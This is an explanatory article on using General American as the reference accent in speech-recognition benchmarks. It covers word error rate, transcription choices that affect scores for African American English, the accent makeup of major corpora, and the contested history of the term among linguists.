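# General American as a reference accent for speech-recognition benchmarks

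## How speech recognition is scored, and what a reference accent does

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into written words. It captions videos, takes dictation and converts spoken requests into text for phone assistants. Researchers compare recognisers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of recordings with transcripts, and the best-known English benchmarks consist largely of mainstream American speech. The accent of that speech is usually called General American, a label for the range of American accents that listeners do not associate with a region, an ethnic group or a class. Whether it is a good reference for other people's speech depends on what the reference is used for and how the scoring works.

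### From recordings to a recogniser

Developers train a speech recogniser by feeding a neural network recordings paired with transcripts. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the steps. Software first measures how much energy the sound has in each band of frequencies, typically every hundredth of a second. The network converts these measurements into letters or fragments of words. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the correct transcript, and repeats this across the whole collection of recordings. OpenAI trained the original version of its Whisper recogniser on 680,000 hours of audio.

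The network learns from this material how sounds correspond to spellings and which words tend to follow which. The word patterns help the system choose between "their" and "there", or guess a word partly masked by traffic noise. Older designs keep the two kinds of pattern in separate components, an acoustic model and a language model, while Whisper and similar models learn both in a single network. In either design, the patterns reflect the people and texts in the training data. Jurafsky and Martin note that recognition is easier when a speaker uses the variety that the system was trained on.

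Developers test the system on recordings that they kept out of training. A scoring program then compares the output with a reference transcript, the human-written text that counts as correct. Accent is only one of the things that affect the score. In figures that Jurafsky and Martin collected from around 2023 and 2024, good systems got 1.4% of words wrong on clearly read audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone calls between strangers and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

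### Accent, dialect and African American English

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, while a dialect also has its own grammar and vocabulary. *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023) points out in a footnote on the phrase "accented English" that everyone has an accent. Speech engineers tend to use the phrase for all speakers except those they started with.

The distinction between accent and grammar matters because they affect different parts of what a recogniser has learned, as a Google team explains in *Accented Speech Recognition* (2022). Unfamiliar pronunciation disrupts the link between sound and spelling. When the grammar is unfamiliar, the system's predictions about word order and word choice are less reliable, so it can get a sentence wrong even when every sound is clear.

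African American English (AAE) differs from mainstream speech in both respects. Many African Americans speak it, though not all, and some researchers call it African American Vernacular English, or AAVE. They usually contrast it with Mainstream American English, a term that covers grammar as well as accent and so is not quite a synonym for General American. Like any dialect, AAE has rules. It developed among enslaved Africans and their descendants through contact between British dialects, African languages and, in some cases, creoles. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) describes a shared core of patterns with regional variation, from Philadelphia to the Mississippi Delta. Early research concentrated on working-class Black men in cities. Later work, reviewed in *Toward Responsible ASR for African American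 English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025), found that AAE also varies with age and gender.

The main public source of recordings is the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), which has about 160 hours of interviews recorded between 1966 and 2019. They come from places that include Detroit, Atlanta, Washington, Rochester in New York State and the small town of Princeville, North Carolina. According to the Google team, the Princeville interviews contain markedly more diverse dialect features than those from Atlanta or Washington, so results labeled "AAE" can cover rather different kinds of speech.

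Three features come up again and again in the research on recognisers.

Consonant cluster reduction means simplifying two consonants at the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test" or "col'" for "cold". Speakers do it more often when the next word begins with a consonant than when it begins with a vowel, and more often in a word like "wind" than in "guessed", where the final consonant marks the past tense. AAE speakers, Appalachian English speakers, white Southerners and standard English speakers all reduce clusters, at different rates.

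The null copula is the absence of "is" or "are" in the present tense, as in "She happy" for "She's happy". Speakers do not drop "was" or "were", and they leave out "is" and "are" only where mainstream speakers could contract them. For example, they don't shorten "I know what she is" to "I know what she", because mainstream speakers can't contract it to "I know what she's".

Habitual "be" is an uninflected "be" that marks something as recurring. "She be working" means that she works regularly, even if she isn't working now, whereas "She working" means that she is working now. Mainstream English has no single word for this habitual meaning, and a recogniser may mistranscribe it. Mojarad and Tang repeat an example from earlier research in which "be comin'" was transcribed as "became".

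A study that samples speakers by race does not necessarily measure dialect. Some African Americans use few or no AAE features, some use them only in certain company, and Jurafsky and Martin describe AAE as the language of African American communities "and others". CORAAL's collectors chose African American speakers, who vary in how much AAE they use. To measure the dialect itself, researchers calculate dialect density, which is how often its features occur in a stretch of speech. Researchers often conflate race and dialect when they describe earlier work. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) compared Black and white speakers, but Mojarad and Tang describe its result as one about AAE speakers, and the Google team describes the study as a comparison between a corpus of AAVE and a corpus of Standard American English.

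### Counting the errors

The standard score is the word error rate, or WER. A program lines up the system's output with the reference transcript so as to need the fewest corrections, and counts the corrections:

WER = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference transcript

A substitution is a wrong word in place of a right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. Because insertions count as errors, the word error rate can exceed 100%.

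Suppose a speaker says "She the bes' cook", with no "is" and no final "t" in "best". To score a recogniser on this, someone must first write a reference transcript, and there are two plausible ways to do it. CORAAL's rule, as Mojarad and Tang describe it, is to spell reduced words in full and keep the speaker's grammar, which gives the four words "she the best cook". A transcriber who standardised the grammar would write the five words "she is the best cook". The invented outputs below show how this choice affects the score.

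| Recogniser's output | Against "she the best cook" | Against "she is the best cook" |
|---|---|---|
| she the best cook | no errors: 0% | 1 deletion: 1/5 = 20% |
| she is the best cook | 1 insertion: 1/4 = 25% | no errors: 0% |
| she the Bess cook | 1 substitution: 1/4 = 25% | 1 deletion, 1 substitution: 2/5 = 40% |
| she is the Bess cook | 1 insertion, 1 substitution: 2/4 = 50% | 1 substitution: 1/5 = 20% |

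In the last row, the system missed the reduced consonant in "best" and wrote the name "Bess", and it added an "is" that the speaker did not say. This counts as two errors in four words when scored against the transcript of what she said, but only one against the tidied transcript, which includes the "is". A recogniser that adds the "is" therefore scores worse than one that leaves it out when the first transcript is used, and better when the second is used.

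The reduced "t" does not cause this problem. Both transcripts have "best", because the word is spelled the same whether or not the speaker pronounces the last consonant, so "Bess" is an error on either view.

In a CORAAL recording, a woman interviewed in Washington in the late 1960s says "They almost alike", with no "are" and with a final consonant cluster in "almost" that speakers often reduce. If a recogniser adds "are", its word error rate on that three-word utterance is 33%.

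Before scoring, developers normally run both texts through a set of clean-up rules, called normalisation. Jurafsky and Martin list five common ones for English: remove transcribers' notes, remove or standardise "um" and "uh", treat "I'm" and "I am" alike, write out numbers and dates, and unify American and British spelling. A system that writes "she's the best cook" therefore gets the same score as one that writes "she is the best cook". None of the five rules deals with an absent copula, as in "she the best cook". Whether to count a missing "is" as a difference is the same kind of choice as whether to count "colour" and "color" as different, though fewer people have had reason to notice it.

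WER also gives every word the same weight. If a speaker says "she be working" and the system transcribes "she working", WER counts one deletion, the same as for a dropped "the", but the meaning has changed from what she habitually does to what she is doing now. Jurafsky and Martin report broad agreement that a measure that gave "Tuesday" more weight than "of" would be better, but no agreement on what it should be.

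### Absolute and relative gaps

The gap between two error rates can be absolute or relative. The absolute gap is one rate minus the other, in percentage points. The relative gap is that difference divided by the lower rate, or by whichever rate serves as the reference.

Two gaps in error rate can be similar in relative terms but very different in absolute terms. Jurafsky and Martin give error rates of 1.4% on the easier half of the LibriSpeech audiobook corpus and 2.6% on the harder half. For telephone calls, the rates were 5.8% between strangers and 11% between family members. The error rate was 86% higher on the harder audiobooks and 90% higher on the family calls, but the absolute gaps were 1.2 and 5.2 percentage points, or 12 and 52 extra errors per thousand words.

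Some papers report accent gaps as absolute differences in error rate and others as relative differences, and the wording does not always make clear which is meant. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the gaps in percentage points but with a percent sign, as in "10% absolute WER". The Google team reports that error rates on AAVE are sometimes as much as 85% higher, which is a relative difference.

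The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a new version of a system cuts the error rate from 10% to 4% on the reference accent and from 20% to 12% on another. Both groups of speakers get better transcripts, and the absolute gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8, but the relative gap doubles from 100% to 200%. A headline could truthfully say that the gap had narrowed or that it had widened. The relative gap is the absolute gap divided by the reference accent's error rate, so as that rate approaches zero, small differences produce very large relative gaps. Readers need both error rates to calculate both gaps, because they can't work out one gap from the other alone.

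### Three jobs for a reference accent

When people call General American the reference accent for speech recognition, they may mean that it is the comparison group in a study, the default accent in the data, or the norm for what counts as an error. An argument for or against one of these often does not apply to the other two.

When a reference accent is used as a comparison group, its error rate is the baseline from which a study measures the gap with other accents. Metzger and colleagues tested 16 recognisers on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they subtracted the error rate of a standard accent, usually Mainstream US English, from that of the accent with the highest error rate. For a collection of British and Irish recordings, the standard accent was Southern British English, so the reference accent does not have to be American.

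Comparing error rates across dialects requires recordings that are alike in other ways. Jurafsky and Martin list an error rate of 16.2% for CORAAL and 1.4% for the easier audiobooks, but CORAAL's recordings are interviews and the audiobooks are read aloud, so we can't tell from those figures how much of the nearly 15-point difference is due to dialect. Some questions can be answered without mainstream speakers. To find out how the null copula affects a recogniser, Mojarad and Tang compared CORAAL utterances in which the speaker left out "is" or "are" with others in which the speaker said it.

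Default content is the mix of accents in the training and test data when nobody has specified an accent. It affects scores through averaging. If 95% of the words in a test set come from speakers of the reference accent, with an error rate of 5%, and the rest come from speakers of another accent, with an error rate of 30%, the overall rate is 6.25%. Cutting the second group's error rate by a third, to 20%, lowers the overall rate only to 5.75%. If a new version raises the second group's rate to 40%, the overall rate rises to 6.75%, and a small improvement for the majority would hide the increase. Metzger and colleagues make this objection to evaluations that report one average over a large mixed corpus.

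The norm for errors is the standard built into reference transcripts and clean-up rules. In the example of the cook, it was the choice between the two transcripts. According to Cunningham and colleagues, annotators who do not know AAE may mislabel its forms, and developers calibrate benchmarks to standardised American English. The norm matters much less than this suggests when speakers differ only in accent, because "test" is spelled the same however they say it. It matters when dialects differ in grammar, and the standard is then written mainstream English more than any accent.

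A researcher can accept mainstream American speakers as a comparison group while also wanting a more varied test set and insisting that transcripts leave "She happy" unchanged.

### Whose speech is in the main corpora

Four collections recur in work on English recognition, and the people in them are American to very different degrees.

TIMIT is the oldest. Texas Instruments and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made it with American defence funding, and the full version appeared on CD-ROM in 1990. It holds about five hours of speech, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus* (1993). The documentation by Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues (1993), *DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus CD-ROM*, lists 630 speakers from eight dialect regions of the United States, 70% of them male. Each read ten sentences, two of which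 were the same for everyone and brought out regional differences. One was "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year". The documentation transcribes one woman's reading sound by sound, showing that she says "greasy" with a "z", a pronunciation typical of the South, but the word transcript just has "greasy". TIMIT's designers took regional accent seriously and balanced the training and test portions by dialect. But the speakers were reading from a script, so the corpus doesn't capture the grammar of their dialects.

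Switchboard consists of 2,430 telephone conversations from the early 1990s in which strangers talked about set topics. It contains 240 hours of speech and about three million words. The Edinburgh corpus's compilers describe the speakers as coming from several dialect regions of American English. AAE grammar could appear in this spontaneous talk, but Mojarad and Tang cite a 2022 study by Martin which found that habitual "be", "done" for completed actions and "ain't" are infrequent in Switchboard, as they are in TIMIT and LibriSpeech.

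LibriSpeech contains about 1,000 hours of audiobooks that volunteers read for the LibriVox project. Vassil Panayotov and three colleagues built it and split it into "clean" and "other" portions. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for librispeech_asr*, they wanted the clean training sets to have, on average, better recording quality and "accents closer to US English". To make the split, they ran all the audio through a recogniser trained on American read speech from the *Wall Street Journal*. They ranked the readers by the errors it made and cut the list roughly in the middle, putting readers with fewer errors in "clean" and the rest in "other". Nobody listened to the readers to label their accents.

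So "clean" means easy for a recogniser trained on American newspaper reading. Recording quality and careful reading also affected the label, so an American with a poor microphone could land in "other" and a careful Scottish reader with a good one in "clean". In his October 2014 README for LibriSpeech, Panayotov called the method "very crude automated means" and warned users not to rely on it completely. He described the 500-hour "other" training set as speech that had missed the clean label "for some (possibly wrong) reason". The speaker file records each reader's gender and amount of audio, but not accent. A very low error rate on the clean test set therefore partly reflects selection by an earlier recogniser trained on American speech.

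Common Voice, which the Mozilla Foundation runs, is the most international of the four. Volunteers record themselves reading sentences, mostly from Wikipedia. Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) lists 99,724 speakers and 3,766 hours for English. Speakers may state their accent. The largest group is "United States English", with 22.2% of clips, followed by England with 7.9% and South Asia with 5.9%. Around two fifths of the clips have no accent label. Men recorded 43.3% of the clips and women 17.8%, and most of the rest don't specify the speaker's gender.

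Metzger and colleagues, drawing on audits of earlier versions, call the most common accent in Common Voice Mainstream US English, but the corpus's "United States English" label is too broad to establish that. Mozilla's list has no category for AAE or for any American region, so speakers from Princeville and Boston would both come under "United States English" unless they chose "other" or left the question blank. Researchers can use the standard accent labels to compare Americans with Scots or Indians, but not to compare groups of Americans with each other.

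Volunteers also vote on whether each recording matches its sentence, and 12.1% of the English clips are in the "invalidated" group. If some of those volunteers took "tes'" for a misreading of "test", their idea of correct speech shaped the corpus before any recogniser was scored on it. Mozilla's datasheet doesn't break down the invalidated clips by accent, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

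## What linguists mean by General American

Linguists have used the term "General American" for a hundred years without agreeing on which accents it covers. Most who still use it mean a range of accents and keep it for convenience, often to compare American speech with British. The scholars who popularized the term had a simpler view of what it meant.

### Three types of American speech

George Philip Krapp, a professor of English at Columbia University, brought the term into circulation in 1925. *The Nationwide Speech Project* (Clopper and Pisoni, 2006) describes how he used grammars and pronunciation guides, some from the eighteenth century, to sort American English into Eastern, Southern and Western dialects. He also called the Western dialect General American, and considered it "not local in character".

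John Samuel Kenyon did most to popularise the term. He taught at Hiram College in north-eastern Ohio and based his phonetics textbook, *American Pronunciation*, first published in 1924, on educated speech in that part of the state. Kenyon (1935) took this to be a fair sample of "the speech of the North", which he thought was almost uniform from New York State westward, above a line drawn west from Philadelphia. By 1930 he was calling this speech General American. He roughly calculated from census estimates that it had 90 million speakers in the United States and Canada, compared with 26 million for Southern and 11 million for Eastern.

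On those figures, 71% of the total spoke General American. But Kenyon used only three main types, so General American included anyone who sounded neither Eastern nor Southern, whether they came from Buffalo or Seattle.

Kenyon had a historical reason for grouping General American speakers together. In the seventeenth century, speakers of standard British English pronounced every "r" in the spelling and gave "half" the vowel of "hat". Londoners later dropped the "r" except before a vowel, and gave "half" the vowel of "father". Kenyon argued that Boston, New York, Richmond and Charleston kept in closer touch with London than the other settlements did, and so took up more of these changes. General American speakers had kept the older pronunciations, but they could differ in many other ways.

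Kenyon did not think General American was the correct way to speak. In his 1930 preface he attacked the "naïve assumption that only one form of speech can be correct" and said he preferred no region's speech to another's. But he was the pronunciation editor of the 1934 edition of *Webster's New International Dictionary*, and people consult a dictionary to learn how they ought to say a word, so his description of one region's speech could easily become a norm for readers elsewhere.

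### A shrinking territory

In 1949 Hans Kurath reported on a large survey of speech in the eastern states. He found an extensive Midland region between the North and the South, a region the three-way scheme had no place for. He concluded that the belief in a General American type had no basis in fact. In *General American English*, Veatch (2005) quotes his remark that "no Southerner or New Englander would ever have made such a generalization".

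In *A Treatise on the Regional and Social Variations of American English*, Takemoto contrasts the traditional scheme, in which General American covered the Middle Atlantic states, the Middle West and the Far West, with Charles K. Thomas's division of the country into ten speech areas. In 1958 Raven McDavid divided it into North, Midland and South. He noted that the differences were sharpest on the Atlantic coast and that there were more transitional areas farther west.

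Linguists who kept using the term applied it to less of the East. According to William Van Riper, whose history of the term was reprinted in a 2014 collection, the Mid-Atlantic states and western Pennsylvania counted as General American in the early twentieth century but not by mid-century. The British phonetician John Wells described the same change for the Inland North, the cities around the Great Lakes from Syracuse to Chicago. Even so, Wells estimated in 1982 that two thirds of Americans had a General American accent.

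The most detailed evidence on where American accents differ comes from a telephone survey that William Labov's team at the University of Pennsylvania carried out between 1992 and 1999. *The Atlas of North American English* (Labov, Ash and Boberg, 2006) maps 762 speakers from cities across the United States and Canada and reports vowel measurements for 439 of them. It defines dialects mainly by sound changes in progress, so a boundary on its maps marks how far a change had spread by the 1990s.

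Labov and colleagues did not include General American among their dialects. They wrote that if anyone wanted to recognise such a type, it would be the pattern formed by Canada, the West and the Midland. When they plotted each region's average vowel measurements, those three and western Pennsylvania lay closest to the middle.

| Region | General American around 1930? | From mid-century? | Near the middle of the 1990s vowel measurements? |
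|---|---|---|---|
| West | yes | yes | yes |
| Midland, from central Ohio to Nebraska | yes | yes | yes |
| Canada | partly | disputed | yes, except the east |
| Western Pennsylvania | yes | no | yes |
| Inland North | yes | no | no |
| Mid-Atlantic, including Philadelphia | yes | no | no |
| Eastern New England, New York City, the South | no | no | no |

Western Pennsylvania is the odd case, since linguists stopped calling its accent General American decades before its vowels turned out to be close to average. Presumably a few noticeable local features are enough to exclude an accent from the category.

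In the Inland North, the accent itself had changed through what linguists call the Northern Cities Shift. Speakers had begun to pronounce the vowel of "bat" higher and farther forward in the mouth, and other vowels moved in turn. The vowel of "cot" moved forward, towards the old position of "bat", while the vowels of "bet" and "but" moved back.

The survey team could detect the Inland North accent by comparing the second formant of the vowels in "bet" and "cot". The second formant is a resonance of the vocal tract whose frequency rises as the tongue moves forward. For a woman in Mason City, Iowa, this frequency was 1,821 hertz in "bet" and 1,403 in "cot", a gap of 418. For a woman in Kenosha, Wisconsin, on the western shore of Lake Michigan, the figures were 1,786 and 1,763, a gap of 23. Among the first 238 speakers the team measured, 47 of the 54 from the Inland North had a gap of less than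 375 hertz, and few speakers elsewhere did.

Cleveland is in this region. Kenyon modeled General American on the accent of the same corner of Ohio, so his model comes from an area that linguists no longer count as General American.

### What the accents share

General American speakers pronounce the "r" in "car" and "fort". They pronounce "t" between vowels as a quick tap of the tongue, called a flap, so "latter" sounds like "ladder" and "metal" like "medal". "Father" rhymes with "bother". "New" and "Tuesday" have no "y" sound after the first consonant, and for nearly everyone "wine" and "whine" sound the same.

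Most of this list describes American English in general. Southerners flap their "t"s too, and "father" rhymes with "bother" almost everywhere except in north-eastern New England and Pittsburgh and among some older New Yorkers. The "r" is more useful for telling accents apart. Americans quickly notice when someone drops it and tend to hear the speaker as regional, ethnic or old-fashioned. But Labov and colleagues show that the "r" has been returning in the South, so many Southerners now differ from General American speakers mainly in their vowels.

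*Towards a Demarcation of a Phonological Reference Accent in North America* (2014) argues that the territory of a North American reference accent would depend on which sounds are used to define it. Rhythm, intonation and consonants vary little, so an accent defined by them would cover a very wide area. Vowels restrict the area most. The paper rejects General American as a reference accent but considers it compatible with the accent it proposes, provided that General American's borders can expand and contract. It treats the vowels of "cot" and "caught" as important in deciding where those borders fall.

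### "Cot" and "caught"

Some Americans use the same vowel in "cot" and "caught", and in similar pairs such as "Don" and "Dawn" or "hock" and "hawk". Linguists call this the low-back merger, because speakers make both vowels with the tongue low and towards the back of the mouth. In a national dialect survey in 2003, about 61% of participants thought they kept the vowels distinct and 39% thought they did not. In a 2009 follow-up, the shares were 58% and 41%.

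Those are people's reports of their own speech, which may be wrong. Kenyon complained that until we have studied some phonetics "we do not know what sounds we ourselves actually pronounce". Labov's interviewers for the Telsur telephone survey avoided this problem by having people say the words, so that a phonetician could judge whether they sounded the same. The Telsur Project's *Large map with full information on Telsur subjects* shows 162 speakers who clearly merged both "cot" with "caught" and "Don" with "Dawn", and 222 who clearly kept both pairs distinct. The merged group is 42% of these clear cases, very close to the 2009 figure, though the interviewers sampled cities rather than the whole population. Other speakers were in between. The merger advances faster before "n", so a speaker can merge "Don" and "Dawn" but still distinguish "cot" from "caught".

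Linguists most consistently use the term General American for the West and the Midland, but in the 1990s these two American regions differed in whether most speakers had merged the vowels of "cot" and "caught." In the first batch of 238 speakers, 23 of the 24 Westerners pronounced the two words alike, compared with only about one in five Midlanders. All seven speakers from the Pittsburgh area also pronounced them alike, and nobody in the Inland North did.

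Veatch uses this kind of difference to argue that General American is not a real dialect. He asks whether it distinguishes "cot" from "caught", "morning" from "mourning", or "Mary" from "marry", and thinks there are no answers because nobody has defined the dialect well enough. This is a practical problem for someone writing a pronunciation dictionary, since each entry has to show one vowel or the other. Some teaching materials deal with it by describing two standard American accents, one Californian and one Midwestern, and giving the Californian one fewer vowel.

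Yet people can hear both kinds of speaker as General American. One reason is that listeners can infer little from the merger about where someone is from. Only about a third of the merged speakers in the first batch were Westerners, and the rest came from places as far apart as Minnesota, Kansas, Pittsburgh and eastern New England. By contrast, a listener can make a good guess at a speaker's region from the Southern pronunciation of "ride" with a single long vowel, something like "rahd". Every Southern speaker in the same batch used this vowel at least sometimes, and the only others who did were a few people in words such as "miles" or "kind".

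The merger is also easy to miss, because few pairs of words depend on the contrast and context nearly always makes clear whether someone means "cot" or "caught". A listener may not notice it until they mistake a friend's "Dawn" for "Don". A recogniser also has to use context to tell such words apart when a speaker has the merger.

The merger can set off changes in other vowels. Fridland and Kendall (2019), in *On the Uniformity of the Low-Back-Merger Shift in the U.S. West*, studied a pattern in California, Nevada and Oregon in which speakers who have merged "cot" and "caught" also pronounce the vowels in "bet" and "bat" farther back in the mouth. Around the Great Lakes, the vowel in "bat" moved forward instead.

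Some Great Lakes speakers now seem to be changing direction, towards the Western pattern. MSU Sociolab's *Chapter on Lansing sound change in Low Back Merger Shift book* (2020) gives a preliminary account of this change, based on a study by Monica Nesbitt, Suzanne Evans Wagner and Alexander Mason of people born in the Lansing, Michigan, area from the 1900s to the 1990s. Lansing was inside General American territory in Kenyon's day but outside it by the time of Labov's survey, and its younger speakers may be moving back towards General American.

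If so, they are joining a different General American from the one their great-grandparents spoke. Kenyon chose the vowels of "father" and "all" as his example of two plainly different vowels that untrained students failed to tell apart. For most Americans, "cot" has the vowel of "father" and "caught" has the vowel of "all", so this is the contrast that merged speakers lack.

### Four ways of defining it

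Under many definitions, General American is any accent without marked features, meaning pronunciations that reveal a speaker's background. Labov's team used "marked" more narrowly, for features that are common in one region and rare elsewhere, which made it possible to count the people who had none.

Of the first 238 speakers, only 41 had none of the marked features on the team's map. Of those, 29 lived in the Midland, a band of states between Ohio and Kansas, and one lived in the West. Most other Westerners combined the low-back merger with a vowel in "too" pronounced far forward in the mouth. The team treated that combination as characteristic of the region, but few people without phonetic training would notice it. Defining General American by the absence of marked features therefore depends heavily on who is listening. By the phoneticians' list, 17% of this sample spoke General American,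 whereas Wells, who was interested in what ordinary Americans notice, could put the share at two thirds of the population.

A definition based on averages does not need a list of features. Labov's team could identify the Midland, the West and most of Canada as closest to the middle of their measurements, regardless of how listeners perceived those accents. But an average depends on which speakers are sampled, and it does not set how far from the middle an accent can be and still count as General American.

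The regions are also open to dispute. *Multivariate spatial analysis of vowel formants in American English* applied a different statistical method to the Atlas data, using 38 vowel measurements from 236 cities. It found patterns similar to the original in the West and the Southeast, but the Midwest and the Northeast were considerably stronger dialect regions than the Midland. A weak Midland is roughly what one would expect if the region is a centre with the least distinctive speech, because a region whose vowels are close to average will not stand out on a map of differences.

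In 2004, William Kretzschmar proposed that linguists stop trying to tie General American to a region. He described it as "a presumed most common or 'default' form" of American English that people associated, without good evidence, with a vaguely defined Midwest. In his view, an accent sounds general because the speaker has suppressed the regional and social features that other people notice and look down on. He preferred the name Standard American English, which he defined as the pronunciation that educated speakers use in formal settings. This pronunciation can vary by place and speaker.

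Kretzschmar connected this with the growth of the suburbs. As wealthier and better-educated Americans came to live and talk mainly among themselves, and to work in a national market, they increasingly believed that educated people should not have a regional accent. The comedian Stephen Colbert, who grew up in South Carolina, has said he avoided a Southern accent because television portrayed Southerners as stupid.

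If Kretzschmar is right, the same person can speak General American at work and not at home. Clopper and Pisoni report that people use fewer stigmatised regional and ethnic pronunciations when they read aloud than when they talk in an interview. Read-aloud corpora such as TIMIT and LibriSpeech therefore probably contain more General American, in Kretzschmar's sense, than their speakers would produce in conversation.

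The other common definition comes from broadcasting. In the 1930s the national radio networks adopted a pronunciation based on inland Northern speech, with every "r" sounded. Film and television followed in the late 1940s, and the newsreader Walter Cronkite became the accent's best-known speaker. The journalist Linda Ellerbee said, "In television you are not supposed to sound like you're from anywhere". "Accent reduction" classes usually teach the same pronunciation. This is the only definition under which General American is close to a single accent, and it describes how broadcasters were trained to speak.

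Some speakers fit one definition but not another. A lawyer in Cleveland who pronounces the vowel in "cot" well forward in the mouth has educated formal speech, but is far from the middle of the Atlas measurements. A farmer in central Indiana may be very close to the middle without trying to sound like a newsreader.

### How listeners group American accents

If General American is whatever speech Americans do not associate with a place or a group, the obvious test is to play them recordings. In a 2006 study, Cynthia Clopper, Susannah Levi and David Pisoni asked listeners without linguistic training to rate how similar pairs of recorded talkers were in regional dialect. The talkers were men and women from four American dialect regions.

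Listeners rated two talkers as more similar if they came from the same region. They also rated talkers of the same gender as more similar, even though they had been told to judge dialect. The researchers found that two dimensions best accounted for the whole pattern of ratings: geography, running from northern to southern accents, and markedness, running from accents with many characteristic features to accents with few.

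The second dimension is the best evidence that General American corresponds to something people hear, because untrained listeners were sensitive to how distinctive an accent was as well as to where it came from. But the result was a scale, with no cutoff where an accent stops being General American. Four regions are also a coarse sample of the country.

Where listeners have lived also affects how they perceive accents. In a doctoral thesis, Clopper compared four groups of listeners, who came from either the North or the Midland and had lived in either one dialect region or several. All four groups were about equally accurate at assigning talkers to six regions, but they differed in which accents they found similar, particularly for the dialects near their own. So an accent may sound unmarked to someone from Indianapolis but not to someone from Detroit.

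Experiments like these need talkers whose origins are certain, which the standard speech corpora did not reliably provide. Clopper and Pisoni found that TIMIT's dialect regions do not match the main dialects in Labov's work, and that it is unclear how the compilers assigned people to them. So they recorded a new corpus, with five men and five women from each of six regions and nearly an hour of speech from each talker. Researchers in this area still use "General American" as a working label. Clopper and Ann Bradlow, for example, used it for one of four dialect groups in a study of how well listeners understand speech in noise.

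### Race, class and prestige

None of this explains why Americans came to hear the accents of the inland North and West as neutral. Dropping the "r" was once prestigious. It was standard in London and spread along the American East Coast, perhaps at first in imitation of Londoners. By the middle of the twentieth century, accents that kept the "r" had become the prestigious ones, and even East Coast speakers were beginning to pronounce it again.

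Thomas Bonfiglio argued in a 2002 book that race and class drove the rise of General American. In his account, Americans who cared about their social standing moved away from accents they associated with groups they looked down on. These groups were African Americans and poor whites in the South, and immigrants from southern and eastern Europe, including large Jewish communities, in the cities of the north-eastern coast. The accents that gained prestige were from areas of the Midwest, the West and the inland Northeast that people associated with white Protestants. He also pointed to the economy of the Great Lakes region, which industrialised rapidly after the Civil War and whose business elite travelled widely, taking the high status of their accent with them.

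A simpler explanation is that broadcasters chose the majority's accent. If Kenyon's figures are even roughly right, most Americans already pronounced their "r"s when the radio networks were choosing a standard, and a national broadcaster had good reason to sound like most of its audience. The entertainment industry's later change also fits a post-war taste for a plain "heartland" voice. But numbers alone don't explain why listeners came to hear a New Yorker's missing "r" as a fault when it could sound refined in an upper-class English accent. Bonfiglio's argument explains this better. Both explanations can be true, since one concerns which accent was widely available as a standard and the other concerns why people wanted to avoid competing accents.

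The usual definition of General American, as an accent with no ethnic or class associations, describes how Americans hear it. If Bonfiglio is right, they hear it that way partly because they associated it with white Protestants of good standing and treated those people as the norm. Many linguists dislike the name for this reason. Kretzschmar's term "Standard American English" was meant to avoid suggesting that one group's speech is the general kind, although "standard" can imply that other speech is worse.

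### A centre without a boundary

When linguists say that there is no single mainstream American accent, they mean that most Americans do not share one sound system, and the figures for "cot" and "caught" support this. They also mean that the General American area cannot be marked off on a map. Linguists have repeatedly moved its boundary, and accents in Lansing may be changing again.

General American has no agreed boundary, but some American accents are closer to the middle than others. The vowels of central Indiana, for example, are closer to the North American average than those of Alabama. Untrained listeners can also hear that some accents are more distinctive than others.

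A reference accent can be useful even if General American does not exist. Veatch denies that it exists, but he still needed something to measure other dialects against, because describing a vowel as "fronted" or "raised" means nothing without a starting point. He therefore constructed a "Reference American", which he called "explicitly a useful fiction". It is usable because he wrote down what it contains. He included distinctions that he does not make in his own Western speech so that he could describe other dialects by the distinctions they had lost.

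Two studies could test a recogniser on "General American speakers", one recruiting them in Oregon and the other in Indiana, and both would be using the term correctly. Most of the Oregonians would pronounce "Don" and "Dawn" alike, but many of the Indianans would not, so the studies would be comparing other accents against different baselines. To compare the results, a reader would need to know where the speakers grew up, how old they were, and whether they were reading aloud or talking.

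## The case for mainstream American speech as the baseline

Many researchers use mainstream American speech as a baseline, but few have argued in print that they should. Clopper, Pierrehumbert and Tamati gave a reason in *Lexical Neighborhoods and Phonological Confusability in Cross-Dialect Word Recognition in Noise*. They wanted to predict which vowels listeners would mishear in two Midwestern accents, and they needed reference positions to describe how the vowels had shifted. They used the vowels of "standard" American English, a variety they called hypothetical. They thought this was a "strong assumption" but defended it by arguing that listeners seem to interpret other accents through the standard one.

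A better defence is that researchers need a baseline to measure a gap in recognition accuracy between accents. This argument doesn't depend on how listeners' minds work.

### Why a gap needs a comparison group

Suppose a recogniser gets 20% of words wrong on recordings of people from Alabama. We can't tell from that figure whether their accent caused the errors, because the microphones may have been poor or the sentences full of unusual names. If mainstream speakers read the same sentences into the same microphones and the error rate is 19%, accent probably matters little. If it is 8%, something about the Alabamians' speech is probably causing errors. The 8% figure also shows that the system can do better under those conditions, so its developer can't blame the 20% on the difficulty of the task.

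Any group could in principle serve as the baseline, but mainstream Americans set a demanding target. Developers have trained most recognisers on their speech, so the error rate for this group is usually among the lowest. If researchers instead compared Alabamians with a group that the system recognised even worse, the system would seem to serve Alabamians well.

Keeping the same comparison group also helps researchers compare results over time. If the Alabamians' error rate falls from 20% to 15% over five years while the mainstream rate falls from 8% to 3%, the system has improved for everyone and the absolute gap is still 12 points. A researcher who had switched comparison groups in between couldn't know that. But this stability comes from reusing the recordings, not from the name "General American". The TIMIT recordings haven't changed since 1990, but young people in Lansing don't sound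 like their parents, so a laboratory that recruits new "General American" speakers every few years may be using a baseline that has shifted.

General American also has plenty of speakers to recruit, even if John Wells's estimate that two thirds of Americans have the accent is much too high. A company can use the error rate on their speech to measure how well its product works for a large share of its customers.

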